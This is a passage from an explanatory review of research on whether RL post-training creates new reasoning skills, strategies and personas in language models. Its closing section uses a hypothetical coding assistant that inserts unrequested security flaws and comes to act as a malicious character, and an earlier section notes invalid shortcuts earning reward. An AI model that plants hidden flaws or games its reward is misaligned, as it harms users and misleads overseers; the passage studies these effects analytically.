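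When a model solves problems but fails tests of the parts, Qu recommends reading its successful solutions. They may use a different method from the one the evaluator expected, or a shortcut. If they use the expected method, the test of the parts is at fault. The step-by-step check makes a shortcut unlikely here, so a prompt for G alone probably fails to elicit an operation that the model performs within a longer solution. Every single-operation prompt in these models' training was for F, so the models may have continued to treat all such prompts as requests for F.

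In a related test, an evaluator gives the model the first $t$ steps of a complete, verified solution and measures how often it finishes the rest, $H(t)$. The difference $H(t) - H(0)$ shows how much those steps help. A large difference is consistent with a model that can carry out the steps but can't arrange them. The test also has the model perform the remaining steps within the problem that requires them.

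It is usually easier to show that a model has a skill than that it lacks one. A correct G in a checked solution shows that the model can perform G, but a model that fails on one kind of prompt may still perform G when prompted differently. Experiments that depend on a skill's absence, including those meant to show that RL created it, therefore need to test for it with more than one kind of prompt. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that coverage of the parts predicts anything that full-solution support doesn't.

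### Training on the parts or on the whole

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practicing individual skills teaches a model to combine them. The tasks used data structures, the standard ways programs store information. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct did RL on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. Another did RL on chains of operations and had to give the final state. Each was trained for 30 steps on problems of length 5 to 10, then tested on lengths of up to 30.

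Training on chains improved performance on chains and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations. Training on single operations often improved performance on them but hardly carried over to chains, especially when the chains alternated between insertions and deletions. The same asymmetry appeared in two other models and in a small trial on requests that required several calls to software tools. In the hardest setting, the model had to work out separate branches of a tree and then merge them. All the models were near perfect on the single operations there, but the one trained only on those operations soon fell to near zero on the full task as problems grew.

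The comparison isn't entirely even, because the model trained on chains got more practice per problem, up to ten operations where a single-operation problem has one. That may explain some of its advantage on chains, but it doesn't explain why near-perfect accuracy on single operations helped so little.

He and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error rate on single operations and $T$ the number of operations in a chain. Under their assumptions, the model's failure rate on chains is at most

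$$C_T\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_T = \max_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}.$$

Here $c$ is a situation the model may face, meaning an operation together with its input. The numerator is the expected number of times $c$ occurs in a correct chain, and $q(c)$ is its share of the single-operation problems. $C_T$ equals $T$ when those problems match the chains perfectly, and is larger when the chains lead to situations that are rare in the single-operation problems.

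The proof that the bound can't be improved uses an example in which a model inserts the numbers from 1 to 20 into an empty list, one at a time, and gets every insertion right except the last. The model is right on 95 percent of single insertions but always fails the whole chain. If its errors were independent and occurred at the same rate, it would complete the chain 36 percent of the time. So accuracy on the parts doesn't determine accuracy on the whole, even when the whole contains nothing but those parts. In the other direction, if a mistake in the first operation ruins the chain, a model that does well on chains must also do well on single operations of the kind that begin them.

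Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result on harder mathematics in *OMEGA*. They wrote 40 problem generators and tested three ways of going beyond the training problems, based on Margaret Boden's account of creativity. To test combinations, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 problems, some needing skill A and others skill B, and then tested it on problems that needed both. The training strongly improved the separate skills, but in almost all settings the improvement didn't reliably extend to the combined problems.

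They also tested harder versions of familiar problems, where RL did better but unevenly:

| Problem type | Gain on the two trained levels | Result on harder levels |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-grid puzzles | 61 points | Gain of 53 points |
| Geometry | 31 points | Gain of 8 points |
| Greatest common divisor | Not compared here | From 6% to 10% on level 3; still 3% on level 5 |

For greatest common divisors, accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3 percent even when the researchers trained on levels 1 to 4.

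These results can be reconciled with those of Yuan and colleagues because the two studies rewarded different things in training. Sun and colleagues rewarded only the separate skills. When Yuan and colleagues did the same in one of their conditions, they got the same disappointing result. They suggest that the missing reward for combining skills explains *OMEGA*'s finding.

The combinations also differ in kind. In the string experiment, the output of one function becomes the input of the next. Sun and colleagues excluded problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other. In one of their examples, the model practices finding the greatest common divisor of integers and the roots of polynomials, then has to find the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$. These factor into $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$. A solver has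 to see that polynomials have common divisors much as integers do, which neither set of practice problems teaches. A model that fails here may be missing that idea more than the ability to combine skills.

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, combined ordinary math problems by making a number in one problem depend on the answer to another. They trained four models, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters, on these pairs and tested them on chains of three. Accuracy was between 69 and 80 percent, compared with 40 to 70 percent for models trained with RL on the original problems. The link between the problems mattered, since a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3 percent on standard benchmarks after training on linked pairs, 28.1 percent after RL on the original problems, and 24.8 percent after training on pairs placed side by side without a link. A typical math problem already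 requires several dependent steps, so training on the original problems also gives some practice at combining, which may help explain why those models scored as high as they did on chains.

### What would make a combination count as new

Three tests can give the question a definite answer. A combination might count as new if the starting model failed to produce it within a stated number of attempts, if the trained model can handle combinations it was not trained on, or if the trained model can combine more skills at once than it did in training.

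No single test is enough to show a new skill. A model that memorized one answer would pass the test of absence. A model may succeed on unpracticed combinations only because it learned the answer format, and it may reach greater depth only because it performs each step more reliably. A result that passes all three tests is much stronger evidence of a new skill.

| Result | Absent before, within a stated budget? | Works on unpracticed combinations? | Works at greater depth? |
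|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, RL on pairs | Partly: 25-point lead on five functions at 1,024 attempts | Yes, with held-out functions | Yes, from two functions to five |
| Qu, Gemma after F and G separately | Yes on test problems, no on training problems | Unclear | Not tested |
| He and colleagues, RL on chains | Not tested | Yes, with new chains | Yes, though accuracy falls |
| Sun and colleagues, RL on separate skills | Not tested | Mostly no | Not tested for combinations |
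| Xu and colleagues, RL on pairs | No: ordinary RL already reached 40–70% | Yes | Yes, from two problems to three |

The string experiment comes closest to passing all three tests, but its three-function result is not strong evidence that the starting model lacked the skill. The model started at 5 percent accuracy on three functions and 1 percent on four, which on average is one success in 20 attempts and one in 100. By the standards of the pass@k studies, it could already solve at least some problems of both kinds. The trained model's lead on five functions is better evidence because it kept growing up to 1,024 attempts.

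Qu's result leaves unclear whether the model can handle combinations it hasn't practiced, because two operations allow few combinations. Only 22 sequences of two to four operations contain both F and G, so the 150 test problems must repeat sequences, and most of those sequences probably also appeared in the 2,000 training problems. The test mainly shows that the model can apply familiar sequences to new digits.

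Researchers can also test transfer and depth together. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tunes models on texts that show one, two or three of the *Skill-Mix* skills, then tests them on combinations of up to five, including skills absent from the fine-tuning texts. The paper also tests models on the full list of skills because the held-out skills come from only some categories, and combining two rhetorical skills might be easier than combining a rhetorical skill with a logical one. How far a combination is from the training examples depends partly on how the researchers sorted the skills.

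### The list of atomic skills decides

All three tests assume a list of atomic skills, which are skills that an experiment treats as having no parts. Yuan and colleagues list 25 functions. These form 600 ordered pairs and 13,800 ordered triples of different functions, so a model that learns to nest them has gained thousands of combinations.

If the list of skills also includes using one function's result as the next function's input, then the same training taught the model one skill, and every deeper nest combines skills it now has. This seems a better description of the experiment, because the ability carried over to functions the model hadn't practiced combining and even to Countdown. The two sides then disagree about whether the starting model could already pass results along but did so too rarely. A defender of the reweighting thesis has to argue that it could, and the model's 5 percent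 starting accuracy on three functions gives that argument some support.

The list of known skills can also be divided more finely. Yuan and colleagues describe their functions as impossible to break down, but `func_16` compares each character with the one before it and copies it only if the two differ. If comparing and copying are listed as separate skills, the first round of training was already training in composition. Inserting into a sorted tree, which He and colleagues treat as a single skill, also takes a series of comparisons to find the right place. The finest list contains only tokens, and everything a model writes is then a combination of known parts.

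Some combinations of known skills can count as new without every combination being new. A list of tokens can't explain why a model solves a problem or fails, because a model that knows all the tokens may do either. A useful list contains skills that the model demonstrably has, and leaves open whether it can combine them. Most combinations of those skills will not be new, because the model manages them without further training, as GPT-4 did with some sets of six skills. A combination is new if the model has the component skills but fails to combine them within the stated budget.

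Researchers could still choose the list of parts after seeing the results. Qu's protocol guards against this by requiring them to fix the breakdown into parts, the number of attempts and the thresholds before anyone sees what RL does. The breakdown has to come from people, a program or a stronger model, not from the model that RL produces. Where several valid breakdowns exist, Qu recommends considering them all. If the model already had every part under one breakdown but lacked a part under another, then whether training taught it to combine the parts or taught it one of them depends on which breakdown is used.

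## Does training create new strategies or choose among existing ones?

Many experiments suggest that RL mostly chooses among strategies the model already has, such as working backward from the result or checking an answer before giving it. The best evidence that RL can also create new ones comes from an experiment in which the model's existing strategy took up too much space to earn a reward.

### One format takes over

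Researchers usually don't know what data a base model was pretrained on, so they can't tell where its strategies came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models on mathematical documents and up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognizable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are short programs, written in a different style in each set, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are written in words. They then ran RL on grade-school math problems, mostly with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and tracked which format the models used.

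In run after run, one format replaced the others, typically within the first pass through the training questions, when accuracy was also rising fastest.

| Solved problems in the pretraining mix | Parameters | Formats before RL | Main format after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 four times over | 150 million | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 eight times over | 150 million | About the same | OpenMathInstruct1 |
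| All three sets | 150 million | Mixed | TinyGSM |
| All three sets | 1 billion | Mixed, with words the least common | Words |

The winning format was usually the one with the highest accuracy before RL, but the second and fourth rows are exceptions. In the second, TinyGSM-style answers were more accurate at the start but lost, and the model ended up worse than the one in the first row. In the fourth, the winning format had been neither the most common nor the most accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model could more easily learn to answer correctly in words. Although every format came from pretraining, picking the most accurate one before RL would have predicted the wrong winner in both cases.

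The tilted distribution doesn't predict such complete takeovers either, since with a small $\beta$ any format that was often right should survive. The takeovers fit better with Chen and colleagues' assumption that each method keeps its own success rate. In their model, a second-best method can gain an early lead, which might explain the second row. A tenfold stronger KL penalty preserved some of the answers in words without lowering accuracy on a single attempt much.

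RL did more than pick a format. One model with a billion parameters had seen solved problems only from TinyGSM, so RL had no other dataset's format to suppress. RL still doubled the model's accuracy on MATH500, which is harder than the training questions, from 4.8 to 9.6 percent.

### Four habits

Two programs in different styles may carry out the same calculation, so a format isn't quite a strategy. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked at habits of reasoning instead. They ran the same RL on two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. For example, a model given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32 might answer $(30-25+3)\times 4$. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

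The researchers had another language model search the answers for four habits: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals, and working backward from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any RL. To find out whether this explained the gap, they fine-tuned Llama on a small set of solutions that displayed the habits, then ran RL again. Llama now did as well as Qwen, even when every solution in the set was wrong, as long as the solutions displayed the habits. When the set contained empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 percent.

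The habits therefore mattered more than correct examples or longer answers. Llama could also learn them from ordinary text. Gandhi and colleagues selected math web pages that showed the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After RL, this version also matched Qwen, while a version trained on pages without the habits improved little.

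RL then selected among the habits. In models that had learned all four, checking and backtracking became more common, while setting intermediate goals and working backward became less common. But each of these last two persisted in models that had learned it with only backtracking. How common a habit became depended on which others were available, as with kinds of output in general.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that RL can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful attempts. This correctly describes how rewards work, but whether a behavior appears depends on how long training runs. Llama did not learn the habits in 250 steps with four attempts per puzzle, but a much longer run might have produced enough examples to reinforce.

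### The "aha moment"

The best-known claim that RL produced a new strategy concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base using GRPO, without SFT. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment" during training, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes as the emergence of an ability to reconsider earlier output, often signaled by words such as "wait".

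In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked whether the model could already reconsider its own reasoning before RL. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 competition-style math problems, with a prompt that asked it to reason before answering, and found that it reconsidered a fair number of times. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula. R1-Zero reconsidered more often, but this didn't necessarily make its answers more accurate.

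They also questioned a second sign of better reasoning, the growing length of R1-Zero's answers. GRPO as DeepSeek used it divides each answer's training signal by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, which encourages long wrong answers. This may explain some of the growth.

*Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) points out that if a model reflects on its answers before training starts, reflection alone can't define an aha moment. It also cites a replication in which the model learned elaborate self-correction without adopting the "Wait, wait" tone.

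Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" itself through the training histories of many models. They examined 18 models trained with RL directly from a base model that almost never used it. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the 18 the word remained almost absent. No similar phrase, such as "hold on", took its place. Four models illustrate the range:

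| Model | Training | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 0 → under 0.01 | 10.8% → 91.4% |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | RL | Under 0.01 → 0.29 | 71.2% → 79.0% |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | RL | 5.07 → 12.68 | 52.3% → 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on another model's reasoning | Under 0.01 → 3.25 | 35.8% → 89.5% |

The first model's gain looks larger than it was because its base model did badly with the researchers' prompt. In OLMo-3, a model whose intermediate versions are public, the word was nearly absent after the main phase of pretraining. It appeared during mid-training, a later phase on more selective data that included model-generated reasoning about problems. RL then more than doubled its frequency.

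General-Reasoner is the exception among the 18. Its base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, produced "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After RL, the word was over a hundred times more frequent and usually began a real correction. Zhang and colleagues saw "Wait" go from rare to nearly six times per response with the same base model. Kou and colleagues suspect that the behavior was already latent in that model, since Qwen's developers had included more reasoning material late in pretraining.

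These results are good evidence about where the word comes from, but weaker evidence about checking, because a model can check its work without any written sign of it. Late in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown run, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A word count would have recorded this as a loss of the strategy. Using another language model to identify revisions is also unreliable, since Kou and colleagues found that such judges can reverse the trend that human readers see.

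### Matching the method to the problem

A cleaner test is to teach a model two strategies and see what RL does with them. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) did this in *Select and Improve* using arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10, so $7+5$ makes 1. Each problem renamed the eleven numbers, which made it harder for the model to rely on ordinary arithmetic. In evaluation problems, the model applied a series of steps to a starting number. In inversion problems, it had to find the starting number from the steps and the result.

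Suppose that adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, in arithmetic modulo 11. Forward reasoning follows the steps in order to get the equation $x+4=3$, then solves it to get 10. Backward reasoning starts from the result, subtracts 1 and then 3, and also gets 10. Either method can solve both evaluation and inversion problems, but forward reasoning is more natural for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion.

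The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solved problems with two to five steps. One copy saw only forward solutions and another only backward ones. A third saw both, with the method for each problem picked at random. They then ran GRPO on problems with six to nine steps, in equal numbers of the two types, and tested the models on new problems of that length:

| Methods taught before RL | Inversion, before → after RL | Evaluation, before → after RL | Overall, before → after RL |
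|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 10.7% → 11.0% | 97.1% → 99.3% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward only | 38.9% → 96.0% | 11.9% → 11.6% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Both | 27.1% → 94.1% | 64.3% → 97.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The single-method models stopped improving at about 60 and 50 percent accuracy. On the type of problem that didn't suit their method, they did little better than random guessing among eleven numbers, which would be right 9 percent of the time. The model with both methods ended up nearly as accurate on each type as the single-method model suited to that type.

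Most of the mixed model's improvement came from choosing the right method more often. Before RL, it chose more or less at random. If it had used each method half the time, as accurately as the single-method models did, it would have solved 25 percent of the inversion problems and 55 percent of the evaluation problems, not far from the 27 and 64 percent it actually solved. RL corrected the choice within about 40 training steps. Accuracy within each method improved more slowly, and only when the RL problems were harder than those in the earlier fine-tuning. With problems of two to five steps, RL still taught the mixed model to choose better, but it made the single-method models slightly worse.

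When the researchers made 90 percent of the RL problems evaluation problems, forward reasoning grew to about 90 percent of the answers. The model was only matching methods to problems, but someone who counted strategies over the whole dataset would have concluded that RL favors forward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking may likewise have spread in R1-Zero because it suited many of the training problems.

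They saw no new reasoning pattern emerge in any of these runs, including a test of composition in which the answer to one small problem became an input to the next. RL greatly improved performance on chains of three to five problems if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual problems.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with the string-function experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which RL did teach a model to combine functions. Differences in the training problems may explain part of the conflict. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for combining two functions, the shortest possible combination, and the model already had some success with longer ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RL with chains of three to five problems. A model that had never seen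 a chain may have solved too few of them to learn from.

### A pattern that no single answer shows

Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for new patterns inside individual answers, and the matching of methods to problems can't appear there. On any one problem, RL raised the probability of the right method from about one half to nearly one. That is a factor of two, and the tilted distribution describes it easily. But a model that picks a method at random on each problem would choose correctly on 100 problems in a row with probability

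$$2^{-100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}.$$

On each prompt, the trained model is a reweighting of the starting model. But as a policy across all prompts, it routinely does something close to this, which we would never have seen the starting model do.

But a low probability over a long list of problems isn't enough to make a policy new. The starting model also had a $2^{-100}$ chance of using forward reasoning on every problem, and most people would call a switch to doing that a change of preference. Matching is different because the choice of method depends on the problem. Mutual information measures this dependence as the number of bits that the type of problem reveals about the method. With equal numbers of both types, the idealized cases are as follows.

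| Model | Forward on evaluation | Forward on inversion | KL divergence from the start, per problem | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Always forward | 100% | 100% | 0.69 nats | 0 bits |
| Matched | 100% | 0% | 0.69 nats | 1 bit |

The second and third models have changed by the same amount when measured one problem at a time, but only the third has learned a rule for choosing. The format takeovers that Zhao and colleagues observed resemble the second model's change, and the mixed model's improvement resembles the third's.

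Sorting outputs one at a time can't reveal this property, just as it can't reveal consistency between answers. Sampling the starting model heavily wouldn't reveal it either, because a thousand attempts at one inversion problem would produce many backward solutions and many forward ones, and so would a thousand attempts at an evaluation problem.

A defender of the reweighting thesis can reply that the starting model must have been able to tell the two types of problem apart, since it could write a sensible solution to either. On this view, RL only connected that distinction to methods the model already had. This seems a fair account of the abilities the model started with, but the starting model lacked the connection, and the trained model applied it to problems it hadn't seen in training.

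### When the old strategy no longer fits

Both methods in that experiment still worked on the problems that suited them, so RL could raise the score just by choosing the right one for each problem. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which the familiar strategy stops working.

The task is a rewriting game with 20 letters. A rule might allow `b` to expand into `dff`, and the reverse step contracts `dff` to `b`. The researchers pretrained a small network from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions. For RL, they gave it a long string and asked it to contract the string to a single target letter, writing out each step. An answer could have at most 256 tokens. On level 1, a solution using single contractions fits within that limit. On level 2, such a solution needs one contraction too many, on level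 3 two too many, and so on up to level 5.

A model can validly save space in two ways. What the researchers call a macro contraction combines successive steps. If the rules contract `ae` to `c` and `bc` to `a`, the model can go straight from `bae` to `a`. A parallel contraction carries out two unconnected steps at once, such as turning `dffae` into `bc`. Neither type appeared in the pretraining data. The reward depended only on whether the answer was well formed and ended with the target letter, so an invalid shortcut could also earn it.

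With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved the following:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 16 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

RL trained the model on problems from levels 1 to 3, and afterward it could also solve problems from levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. Its single contractions improved first. Macro contractions began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single ones by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions came later. By the end, most of the macros in the model's answers had already appeared in its answers at earlier checkpoints.

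Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems improved the model faster at first, then stopped helping. It also produced many shortcuts, but a large share of them broke the rules of the game. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by what each method does with failed answers. Suppose a group of $G$ answers contains $n$ successes, and some rewrite appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO then pushes the rewrite up or down according to the sign of

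$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

If two answers in a group of four reach the target, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures, the rewrite's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures is $1/2 - 1$, so GRPO makes it rarer. Rejection fine-tuning ignores the failures, so it reinforces the invalid step along with the rest of the successful answer. The two methods would push the model in the same direction with unlimited samples and very small updates, but real training uses limited samples and larger updates.

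Abdulsalam and colleagues say their results challenge the view, which they attribute to Yue and colleagues, that RL only reweights complete solutions the base model already has. Their evidence is strong on levels 4 and 5, where the pretrained model failed in all 32,768 attempts. Its average success rate on those levels was therefore very probably below one in 10,000.

The evidence that the shortcuts themselves were absent is weaker. The pretrained model solved three problems on level 2 and one on level 3, where single contractions can't fit within the limit, so those four solutions must have contained a shortcut, valid or not. RL therefore had occasional shortcuts to work with, and level 1 gave it more chances to find them on problems the model could often solve anyway. RL amplified an existing strategy if the strategy is taking a shortcut now and then, but built a new one if the strategy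 is using valid shortcuts reliably enough to finish a long problem.

### What pretraining had to supply

The researchers also varied the pretraining data by changing a weight $\rho$, which set how strongly the random chains favored contractions over expansions when both were possible. For example, if three expansions and one contraction are available and would be equally likely without the weight, the contraction has a probability of $1/4$ when $\rho=1$ and $4/7$ when $\rho=4$. Models pretrained with a higher $\rho$ developed macros earlier and used more of them after RL, while models pretrained with a low $\rho$ never reliably developed them.

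A higher $\rho$ makes contractions both more common and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the researchers made a dataset with about as many contractions as $\rho=2$ produces but fewer in succession. The model pretrained on it behaved much like one pretrained with $\rho=1$. The model apparently had to see contractions in sequence, not just often, before RL could teach it to merge them.

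The base model had practiced runs of contractions but had never merged any. Abdulsalam and colleagues say that pretraining supplied weak ingredients and RL assembled them into procedures. The same facts also fit a careful version of the reweighting thesis, in which the runs count as the strategy and a macro is a run with its middle lines left out.

### Boolean circuits

In the rewriting game, each macro is a fixed string of letters, so the network could have memorized the useful ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a much larger pretrained model. The task was to simplify Boolean circuits, which are chains of logical operations on true or false values. They replaced the names of the operations with arbitrary tokens and used SFT to teach the model what the tokens meant and how to remove one operation at a time. They then ran GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens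 per answer.

Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that could be solved in single steps within the limit. It rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four longer levels within 16 attempts. Every step in those solutions passed an exact check, and each solution used at least one macro.

The circuits also show how far the macros transferred. Below, $X$ and $Y$ stand for any expression, and $\oplus$ is exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true.

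| Simplification | Did RL require it? | Circuits on which the model applied it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X \wedge (Y \oplus \neg Y) \to X$ | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X \vee (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | No | 7 of 9 |
| $(X \wedge Y) \vee X \to X$ | No | 0 of 11 |

The SFT examples demonstrated none of these simplifications. The researchers renamed the variables in every problem, so the model can't have memorized particular strings. The third simplification is the most interesting because the model never needed it in training. It is also similar to the first two, since in all three, part of the expression always has the same value and drops out. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it.

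Qwen3-4B may have already learned these simplifications in pretraining and only had to recognize the operations behind the arbitrary tokens. The fourth row is some evidence against this. Its simplification is a standard law of Boolean algebra that probably appeared many times in the model's pretraining data, yet the model never used it in 11 opportunities. If RL had only unlocked textbook knowledge, we might expect the model to have used it at least once.

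### Why the two studies disagree

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no new strategies, while Abdulsalam and colleagues found many, partly because they counted differently. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sorted answers into forward and backward reasoning, and treated better composition as an improvement to an existing strategy. By that standard, a model that learns to merge contractions has only improved a strategy it already had. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared every rewrite with the list of rules and counted each valid merged step as a macro. If the arithmetic models had begun to merge steps, a classifier that looked only for forward or backward reasoning wouldn't have detected it.

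The tasks also created different incentives. On the harder levels of the rewriting game and the circuits, the length limit made it impossible to earn a reward with single steps alone. In the arithmetic task, the mixed model always had a working method available, so inventing a third would have added little reward.

The length limit can't be the full explanation, because the forward-only model did little better than guessing on inversion problems. A new method would have helped it, but it never learned one. Backward reasoning may have been too different from anything it had been trained to do. The model would have had to start from the other end of the problem and reverse every operation, with no reward for reversing just one. A macro requires only one small change to a familiar sequence, and each one that works saves space immediately.

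Training time may have mattered too. The arithmetic runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, while macros began to spread in the rewriting runs only around iteration 5,000. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the arithmetic runs may have used more answers per step. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that longer RL on harder problems might produce new capabilities, and they consider how this happens perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

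### Sharpening and discovery

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue in a blog post that RL can create new strategies or choose among existing ones, depending on the conditions. They expect it to make the base model's existing successes more frequent, which they call sharpening, when answers have to be short (by their definition, under about 8,192 tokens), when the training problems are all of one kind, and when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. In these conditions, the easiest way to get more reward is to repeat what has already worked. Each success makes the same kind of answer more likely, so the model explores less and less.

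On one account, RL is likely to discover new strategies when it teaches a model to chain skills it already has. This depends on the model being better at some skills than others, especially better at checking an answer than at producing one. Such a model benefits from proposing an answer, checking it and trying again if it is wrong. Suppose each proposal independently has a 20 percent chance of being right, and the model can always tell whether it is. One proposal succeeds 20 percent of the time, while a chain of up to ten succeeds $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89 percent, of the time.

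RL therefore rewards longer chains, even if the base model seldom writes them. If the base model continues after a wrong proposal 30 percent of the time, it will do so nine times in a row about once in 50,000 tries. Each continuation is ordinary for the base model, but the whole chain is rare enough that most evaluations would miss it. Setlur and Kumar count the long chain as a discovery. They also expect a model that has learned to chain this way to solve harder problems when it can write more than it could in training.

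They support the argument with an experiment on problems that a fine-tuned model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. RL that rewarded only the final answer rarely made these problems solvable, but RL that also rewarded progress at intermediate steps made many of them solvable.

The results of Abdulsalam and colleagues don't fully fit this account. The models' answers were limited to 128 or 256 tokens, the problems were all of one kind, and the reward depended only on the outcome and the format. Setlur and Kumar expect sharpening under these three conditions, but the models still developed shortcuts that they had rarely or never used before. A short limit stops a model from building long chains of attempts, but it also removes the reward for existing strategies that no longer fit. Whether a short limit encourages repetition or discovery seems to depend on whether the strategies that already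 worked for the model still fit within it.

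## Is the persona of a fine-tuned model a new one?

A persona shows in a model's answers to almost any prompt, rather than only in how it solves one class of problems, as a strategy does. Like the matching of methods to problems, it is therefore a property of the policy across prompts. One patient answer to a tax question can't show that a persona is new, because every base model was trained on many patient answers and will sometimes write one.

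### A model that can play anyone

Many researchers think a model already learns its characters during pretraining. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a network has to predict what a particular kind of person would write, so it learns to imitate many kinds of people. The pseudonymous writer janus popularized this idea in the essay *Simulators* in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that a language model is a simulator rather than an agent with a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. On this view, any agents are characters in the text the model generates.

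In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theater. The model keeps a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows it as the conversation continues. They write of "an infinity of characters". *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) goes further and claims that all possible simulated characters already exist in the model.

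If the pretrained model already contains every possible character, no fine-tuned persona can be new, but only in the sense that no text can be new because the softmax already gives every possible text a nonzero probability. A list with one character for every possible way of answering every prompt will include the persona of any fine-tuned model.

### Selecting and refining

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give a more definite version in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate diverse characters, and that post-training "elicits and refines" one of them, which they call the Assistant.

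In its formal statement, the persona selection model treats the base model as holding a distribution over characters that the Assistant might turn out to be. Each training example is evidence about which one it is. Written as Bayes' rule, the share of character $c$ after training on prompts $x_i$ with answers $y_i$ is

$$P_1(c) \propto P_0(c)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, c),$$

where $P_0(c)$ is the character's share before training and $p(y_i|x_i,c)$ is the probability that this character would give the trained answer. Suppose a coding assistant could be any of three characters, and the training examples show it inserting security flaws that nobody asked for:

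| Character | Chance of inserting a flaw unasked | Share before | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 1% | 97% | 39% | 1% |
| Careless | 30% | 2% | 24% | 18% |
| Malicious | 90% | 1% | 36% | 81% |

If the malicious character also hopes to harm people, the model will express that hope in conversations that have nothing to do with code, even though no example mentioned it. If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a class on security, all three characters would have written it about equally often, so their shares would hardly have changed.

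The selection view differs from the trivial one by giving a reason to expect traits that were not trained. The list of all possible characters includes one who inserts flaws but is otherwise kind, and the trivial version gives no reason to expect the malicious character instead. The selection view has to assume a limited set of characters, whose traits go together as they did in the pretraining text.

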